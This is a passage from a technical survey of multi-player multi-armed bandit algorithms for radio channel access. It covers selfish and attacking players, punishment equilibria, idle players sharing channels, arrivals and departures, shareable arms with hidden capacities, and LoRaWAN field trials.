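A player who rigs its rank gains nothing when the order rotates, because it chooses first equally often with any rank. Using only M orders instead of all M! saves time but is accurate only on average. In the three-player example, the players earn 1.15 or 1.10 per round depending on the ranking, for an average of 1.125.

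A selfish player whose favourite arm nobody else wants could claim someone else's favourite and then use its own. This would hurt the other player without reducing the liar's own reward. To catch such lies, once everyone has sent a list, each player occasionally visits an arm that another player should be using and starts a punishment if nobody is there. Each player makes these visits with probability √(log T)/T per round, or about three times in a game of 100,000 rounds. In the three-player case, a liar goes undetected for about 29,000 rounds on average. More frequent inspections would catch liars sooner, but two inspections that happen to coincide can themselves set off a punishment.

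RSD-GT's RSD-regret is of order $MK\log T/\Delta^2+MK^2\log T$, where Δ is now the smallest difference between neighbouring means among any player's best arms. But punishing a deviator requires knowing roughly what the arms are worth to it. Boursier and Perchet therefore assume that every player's mean for arm k lies within a factor 1 ± δ of a common value $\mu_k$. The equilibrium result requires

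$$\delta<\frac{1-\sqrt\gamma}{1+\sqrt\gamma}.$$

With three players, this allows differences of up to 11% from the common value when there are five arms, but only 2.6% when there are 20. The three-player example is far outside any such range, since arm 2 is worth five times as much to player 2 as to player 1. Uniform punishment, which requires no knowledge of the means, also fails there, because player 1 would earn 0.9 × (2/3)² = 0.40 on arm 3 while being punished, but only 0.36 by cooperating.

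Within the permitted range, serial dictatorship is a good target. Each player earns at least the average of its own M best means, so the total is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) of the best matching's, which is more than 80% with five arms and three players. RSD-GT therefore covers cases where players differ too little for the matching to matter much. It is an open question whether any rule can withstand selfish players when the means differ more.

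### The cost of the threat

Punishment also hurts the honest players. If two players punish with the scaled probabilities and the deviator switches to arm 4, each punisher earns 0.53 per round instead of 0.8. If all three punish because of a false alarm, each earns 0.34 per round, and the group gets only 43% of the ideal reward until round T.

SIC-GT treats any unexpected collision after the start as a deviation, so a single sensing error is enough to trigger punishment. If each player wrongly senses a collision once in a million rounds on average, the chance that at least one of three players does so within 100,000 rounds is about a quarter. Radios make such errors, although the model rules them out.

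An attacker can trigger the punishment with a single collision. In the attack described in *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions*, the attacker at first plays like any other player, collides once with a player of its choice and then stays silent. The honest players keep punishing the absent attacker for the rest of the game, so their regret grows in proportion to T. In the running example with one attacker, the two honest players could earn 1.7 per round on arms 1 and 2 but earn about 1.05 while punishing.

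The paper also gives reasons to doubt that selfish players would respond to the threat as the theory assumes. They may not know which rule the others follow, and the equilibrium is not unique. A newcomer running UCB would collide with the others and trigger a punishment it did not know about.

Even informed players may not believe the threat. A subgame-perfect equilibrium requires that the rules remain an equilibrium after every possible history, including after a deviation. SIC-GT's punishment does not meet this requirement in the running example. While the other two punish, a player earns 0.34 by joining in and 0.40 by moving to arm 4, so it would rather stop punishing. All three would earn even more by forgiving the deviator and returning to the rotation, and a deviator who expects this has little reason to fear punishment. Boursier and Perchet leave stronger notions of equilibrium, including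 subgame perfection, to future work.

Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues (2026), in *Test-then-Punish*, study the same difficulty in repeated games without bandits or collisions. Their players agree to choose actions with certain probabilities but see only the actions, so they need a statistical test to detect a deviation. Once the test signals one, punishment is permanent. One version of the test keeps the chance of ever punishing an innocent player below a chosen level, even in an infinite game. This version gives only a Nash equilibrium and covers only deviators who keep to one fixed way of playing. The other version tests separate batches of rounds. It handles every deviation and is subgame perfect in a slightly relaxed sense, but it does not limit false punishments over the whole game.

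Several selfish players can distort even the robust count. Two who always share one arm look like a single player, so the others estimate M − 1 players. Deviators who stay on different arms raise the estimate instead. Suppose three of four players sit on arms 1, 2 and 3 of the five arms during the count. The honest player collides in 60% of its rounds and estimates five players. It then takes turns on all five arms and earns 0.6 per round instead of 0.7, while the other three earn 0.72 each. Boursier and Perchet's guarantees extend to several selfish players in the homogeneous case only if everyone knows M beforehand. In RSD-GT, two selfish players could also fix their relative places in the order of choice, and rotating the order would then no longer be enough to make the draw fair.

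## Players who are often idle, come and go, or can share an arm

The guarantees so far mostly assume that every player chooses an arm in every round until T, and that an arm can serve only one player at a time. Real radio devices often violate these assumptions. A device that obeys the 1% duty-cycle limit in the European 868 MHz band is silent in at least 99 rounds out of 100, so an arm reserved for it would be almost unused.

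### When idle players should share an arm

Suppose that player i is active in each round with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. If a set S of players shares arm k, the arm pays only when exactly one of them is active. Its expected reward per round is

$$\mu_k f(S),\qquad f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}\Bigl[\,p_i\prod_{\ell\in S\setminus\{i\}}(1-p_\ell)\Bigr],$$

where each term of the sum is the probability that player i is active and the others on the arm are not.

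The best allocation of three players to the five arms of the running example depends on how active they are. The table gives their total expected reward per round.

| Allocation | Active 50% of the time | Active 10% | Active 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| one player each on arms 1, 2 and 3 | 1.200 | 0.240 | 0.0240 |
| two on arm 1, one on arm 2 | 0.850 | 0.242 | 0.0258 |
| all three on arm 1 | 0.338 | 0.219 | 0.0265 |

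Players who are active 10% of the time should leave arm 3 empty, because two players on arm 1 rarely collide. Players who are active 1% of the time should all use arm 1.

An arm can still become too crowded. Adding player j to arm k changes the total reward by

$$\mu_k\,p_j\prod_{i\in S}(1-p_i)\left(1-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right).$$

The sum in the last bracket is the arm's load. Once the load reaches 1, adding another player leaves the reward unchanged or lowers it. If each player is active 1% of the time, the load reaches 1 at 99 players, and exactly one of them is active in about 37% of rounds.

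### Why the best allocation is hard to find

If all players are equally active, a greedy rule finds the best allocation. It places the players one at a time, each on the arm where that player adds the most reward, and leaves out any player who would add nothing. Hiba Dakdouk showed this in a 2022 thesis and conjectured that the problem becomes hard when activity rates differ. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues proved the conjecture in October 2026 by showing that the problem is then NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

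Their proof starts from a known hard puzzle, which asks whether 3m given numbers can be split into m groups of three with equal sums. Each number becomes a player whose activity is a tiny multiple of it, and each group becomes an arm with mean 1. If the activities on arm k add up to $\beta_k$, then the arm's reward is approximately

$$\beta_k-\beta_k^2+\sum_{i\in S_k}p_i^2 .$$

Summed over all arms, the first and last terms give the same total however the players are divided, so the best allocation minimises the sum of the squares $\beta_k^2$. This sum is smallest when all arms have equal totals. A method that always finds the best allocation would therefore also solve the puzzle.

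The greedy rule still earns at least 1/e, or 37%, of the best possible reward, whatever order it places the players in. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues also show that no higher fraction can be guaranteed for every order. Suppose nine players are each active 10% of the time, a tenth is active 90% of the time, and two arms have means 1 and 1/30. If the rule places the nine first, it puts them all on arm 1 and the tenth on arm 2, which earns 0.42 per round on average. Giving arm 1 to the busy player and arm 2 to the others earns 0.91. In examples of this type, the ratio of the greedy reward to the best possible reward falls towards 1/e as the number of players grows.

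Placing the most active players first raises the guarantee to 1/√e, or about 61%. A player active more than half of the time creates a load above 1, so it should have its own arm, which the sorted rule provides. In the example above, the sorted rule finds the best allocation.

The order hardly matters for devices that are rarely active. If every player is active with probability at most q, the greedy rule achieves at least $e^{-q}$ of the best total, whatever the order. For devices under the 1% limit, that is at least 99%.

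### What selfish players do to a crowded network

Players who choose their own arms can get far less total reward than a controller could get by assigning them. Suppose M players are each active half of the time, and two arms have means 1 and $4^{-M}$. With M = 10, the second arm has a mean of about one millionth, so every player prefers arm 1, even if the other nine also choose it and leave it free in only one round out of 512. Everyone choosing arm 1 is the only equilibrium in which players keep to fixed arms, and its total expected reward is 0.0098 per round. A controller would assign one player to each arm and keep the other eight from playing, for a total of about 0.5, or about 51 times as much. In general, the ratio is at least $2^{M-1}/M$, which grows without limit as M increases.

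The comparison depends on whether the controller can silence players. A selfish player never stays silent, because even a tiny chance of a reward is better than none. In the three-player table above, nobody needs to be silent, and selfish players reach the best allocation in every column.

Arroues-Paykin and colleagues also prove that players lose little by choosing selfishly if the arms are similar and not too crowded. If no player is active more than 1% of the time, the means lie between 0.7 and 0.9, and the average load is 1, then a controller can earn at most 1.31 times as much as selfish players. If the arms are equally good, this bound falls to 1.02. With five times as many players, the bound for means between 0.7 and 0.9 rises to about 14.

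### Learning while mostly idle

These results assume that everyone knows the means and the activity rates. A controller who knows only the rates can learn the means with a UCB rule and has regret of order $\sqrt{K\min(K,M)\,T\log T}$. But the benchmark for this regret is only the fraction of the best total that the greedy rule guarantees, so the controller could still lose up to 39% of the best total in every round.

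Boursier and Perchet report in their survey that, when all players are equally active, Hugo Richard and colleagues found a centralised rule whose regret stays constant as T grows, provided that the best allocation uses every arm. Playing that allocation gives information about all the arms, so the controller doesn't need to explore separately.

Players without a controller face a harder problem, because they communicate through forced collisions, which need both players to be active. If two players are each active 1% of the time, independently of each other, they are both active in about one round in 10,000. In a game of 100,000 rounds, this happens about ten times, which is enough to send about ten bits. Zhou and colleagues extend their algorithm to players who are active at regular intervals, so players can predict when they will both be active. Arroues-Paykin and colleagues call decentralised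 learning a major open challenge for players with different random activity rates.

### Arrivals and departures

Players may also join or leave for good during the game, so the benchmark changes with the number of players present. If two players are present in a round, regret is measured against the two best arms, and if a third joins, against the best three.

Even a single departure can cause lasting losses. Suppose player 1 has settled on arm 1 and player 2 on arm 2, and both run UCB. Player 2 has received only zeros from arm 1, so it tries that arm more and more rarely. If it tries arm 1 in round 60,000 and player 1 leaves just afterwards, player 2 will not try arm 1 again until around round 83,000. Until then it loses 0.1 in reward per round, or about 2,300 in total. The wait is proportional to the time already played, so the loss can grow in proportion to T.

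The earliest methods restart learning at fixed intervals. Rosenski and colleagues divide the game into √(NT) equal epochs, where N is the number of arrivals and departures, and run Musical Chairs again in each one, so an arrival or departure disrupts at most one epoch. According to Boursier and Perchet, the regret is of order $\sqrt{NT}\,K^2\log T/\Delta^2$. Ignoring constants, this is about two million units in the running example with N = 4, more than eight times what three players could earn. The players must know N, a lower bound on the gap Δ, and when each epoch starts.

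Other algorithms solve only part of the problem. Meghana Bande and Venugopal Veeravalli lengthen the epochs over time so that players don't need to know N, but every newcomer must know which epoch it has joined. The *SIC-MMAB* paper includes an algorithm for players who arrive at any time but never leave. Hanawal and Darak's algorithm recovers from arrivals and departures only if enough time passes between them.

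### Noticing newcomers without a clock

ACE, the algorithm in *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits*, doesn't need a shared clock or restarts. Players know K, T and an upper limit m on the number of players present at once, and they can sense collisions. They don't know when the game began or when others arrive. Each player keeps a list of arms it believes others occupy, and acts in pairs of rounds.

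1. While exploring, the player draws a random arm that is not on its list and pulls it twice. With a small probability ε, it uses the second pull to check an arm on the list instead.
2. It adds an arm to the list if both pulls collided in about 85% of its recent pairs there.
3. It settles on an arm if both pulls were free of collisions and the arm is clearly better than every other unlisted arm.
4. After settling, it keeps checking listed arms with probability ε. It removes an arm from the list if at least 14% of its recent checks there were free of collisions. If the removed arm might be better than its own, it starts exploring again.

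The 85% threshold distinguishes occupied arms from unoccupied ones. On an occupied arm, both pulls collide at least 90% of the time, because the occupant rarely leaves it. On an unoccupied arm, only other explorers can cause collisions, and each of them pulls it with probability at most 1/m, so both pulls collide at most 82% of the time.

A player that pulls an arm twice in a row without a collision also knows that no other player has settled on it, because a settled player pulls its arm at least once in any two consecutive rounds. So two players never settle on the same arm.

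The regret is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}+\log T/\Delta^2$, where Δ is now the smallest difference between neighbouring means among the best m + 1 arms. The first term comes from watching for departures. Checking listed arms adds regret proportional to εT, while slow detection of a free arm adds regret proportional to (log T)/ε. The two are equal when ε is about √(log T/T), which gives the $\sqrt{T\log T}$ term.

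The guarantee requires m to be at most K/2, so it does not cover three players on five arms. It would cover them with six arms, but 100,000 rounds would be too few. A newcomer needs about 8,500 double collisions on an arm to list it as occupied, and it tries each arm in only one of every six pairs of rounds, so this takes more than 100,000 rounds. The √T term alone allows a regret of 1.6 million units.

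In simulations with 10 players, 20 to 100 arms and about two million rounds, ACE's regret levelled off after a short period of growth. When players on good arms left midway, the regret of MCTopM, Game of Thrones and the *SIC-MMAB* paper's algorithm for arrivals grew in proportion to time. Independent UCB players did about as well as ACE in some tests, but with several choices of the bonus their regret rose steeply later. The restart version of Musical Chairs did poorly, but it ran without the clock and the exact gap that it needs, so this result is weak evidence of how well it does with them.

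### Collisions that only lower the reward

Modern radios can sometimes transmit at a reduced rate despite interference. *Multi-player Multi-armed Bandits with Collision-Dependent Reward Distributions* (Shi and Shen, 2021) therefore lets colliding players receive a random reward with a lower mean. It assumes that a colliding player's mean reward on any arm is lower than a lone player's on the worst arm, and that players know two numbers separating these two sets of means. The players should then still occupy the top-M arms, one each.

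Letting colliding players earn rewards makes messages harder to read when players see only their own rewards. If collisions always give 0, a positive reward means that the sender stayed away. Otherwise, a collision can also give a positive reward, so the receiver can mistake a 1 for a 0 as well as a 0 for a 1. Suppose an arm gives a reward with probability 0.7 to a lone player and 0.3 to colliding players. If the sender repeats each digit and the receiver compares its average reward with 0.5, then by Hoeffding's inequality 144 rounds per digit are enough to keep the chance of a misreading at or below 1/T for T = 100,000. Ten rounds would be enough if collisions always gave 0.

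Shi and Shen shorten this communication with error-correcting codes. Repetition needs about log T rounds for each digit, while a good code sends the whole message in a number of rounds proportional to the message length or to log T, whichever is larger. The regret then approaches that of a central controller, although the players still need a shared clock and labels. In their experiments, the choice of code strongly affected the regret.

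*Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels* (2026) considers players whose chance of a reward on an arm can depend on whether they collide there. If collisions don't change that chance on any arm, identical players cannot detect each other or send messages, and no rule can break the symmetry between them. However, they also lose nothing by colliding.

### Splitting an arm's reward

In *Competing for Shareable Arms in Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandits*, colliding players split the arm's reward equally on average. Collisions waste no reward, but selfish players may crowd onto the best arms and leave others unused.

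With three players on the running example, selfish choices do no harm, since each player would rather have one of the top three arms to itself than share. A fourth player can earn 0.4 alone on arm 4 or 0.45 by sharing arm 1, so it shares arm 1. The four players then earn a total of 2.4 per round, although they could earn 2.8 if the fourth used arm 4.

In the equilibrium, arm k gets $\lfloor \mu_k/z \rfloor$ players, where z is the largest number for which these counts add up to at least M. In this example z = 0.45, which gives two players on arm 1 and one each on arms 2 and 3.

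With $M$ players and $K$ arms, the best total reward is at most $(M+\min(K,M)-1)/M$ times the total at equilibrium. This bound is 1.75 for four players on five arms and is always below 2. Selfish choice does much less harm here than among often-idle players who destroy each other's rewards when they collide, because a crowded arm still yields its full reward.

Players who don't know the means can learn the equilibrium with SMAA, an algorithm adapted from Alternate Exploration. Each player computes the equilibrium from its own estimates, and the players rotate through its places. An arm with two places appears twice in the rotation. A player's regret is of order log T, measured against its best choice in each round given what the others do. A player who deviates gains at most order log T. The guarantee requires that no two possible shares are equal, which fails in the running example because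 half of arm 2's mean and all of arm 4's mean are both 0.4.

### Arms with a hidden capacity

*Meet Me at the Arm* (Hu and Pacchiano, 2026) also lets players share an arm, up to an unknown capacity that can differ between arms. If the number of players on an arm is within its capacity, each receives an independent reward with the arm's mean. If it exceeds the capacity, they all receive 0. Players see only their own rewards. If arm 1 in the running example can hold two players and the others one each, the highest expected total reward for three players is 2 × 0.9 + 0.8 = 2.6 per round, compared with 2.4 when every arm can hold only one.

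Their algorithm, A-CAPELLA, finds the capacities by sending players to the arms in groups.

1. Players visit every arm alone, then in pairs, then in threes, and so on up to M. If an arm pays lone visitors but never pays pairs, its capacity is 1.
2. Player 1, the coordinator, picks a good arm for messages and stays on it. Other players who visit in a group that should fit receive a run of zeros and recognise the signal. All players check for signals at times set by powers of nine, as in Pacchiano and colleagues' earlier algorithm.
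3. The players explore in turn until player 1 can split the arms into a clearly better and a clearly worse group. It announces the split in K bits.
4. The players test the capacities in the better group, assign players to arms that are certain to be needed, and repeat the process with the rest.

If the best arm can hold everyone, the players need no signals and can each run UCB. Otherwise the regret is of order

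$$\frac{K^2M\max(M,K-V)}{\Delta}\,\log(TMK),$$

where V is the number of best arms needed to hold all players, and Δ is the smaller of the differences between the V-th best mean and its two neighbours. In the example V is 2, and the bound is about 32,000 units at T = 100,000 before an unspecified constant, compared with an ideal total of 260,000. Hu and Pacchiano acknowledge that the algorithm is complex and that players must know M and their own labels from the start.

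### Trials with real radios

Field tests use much simpler rules. In *IoTligent*, Moy (2019) reported the first learning devices in a working LoRaWAN network. The devices learned from their own transmissions which channels to use, and the network needed no changes. In the trial that Moy and Lilian Besson ran in Rennes, a learning device had twice the success rate of one that chose channels at random after 129 transmissions.

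The result supports single-player learning but tests almost none of the multi-player theory. The surrounding traffic did not adapt to the device, so interference from other devices was part of each channel's mean reward. The device did not have to divide the best channels with other learners, and it used no ranks or forced collisions. A sample of 129 transmissions is also far too small for most of the algorithms above. A meter that transmits every ten minutes would need almost two years to play 100,000 rounds.

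Besson, Bonnefoi and Moy (2019), in *GNU Radio Implementation of MALIN*, connected one or several learning devices to a gateway in a laboratory while a generator imitated interference from many other devices. This setup was somewhat closer to the multi-player problem because the learning devices could collide with each other, but the generated traffic did not come from learning devices.

*Decentralized Adaptive Spectrum Learning in Wireless IoT Networks* (Abdelghany et al., 2022) reports a later trial, on a real device, of learning rules that also account for channel quality. These rules lost 4.1 times fewer packets than random channel choice when conditions were stable and 2.4 times fewer when conditions changed abruptly. One of the rules also learned faster than ordinary UCB. This trial, too, measured how well one device adapts to its surroundings, so it does not show whether many learning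 devices would settle on different channels.
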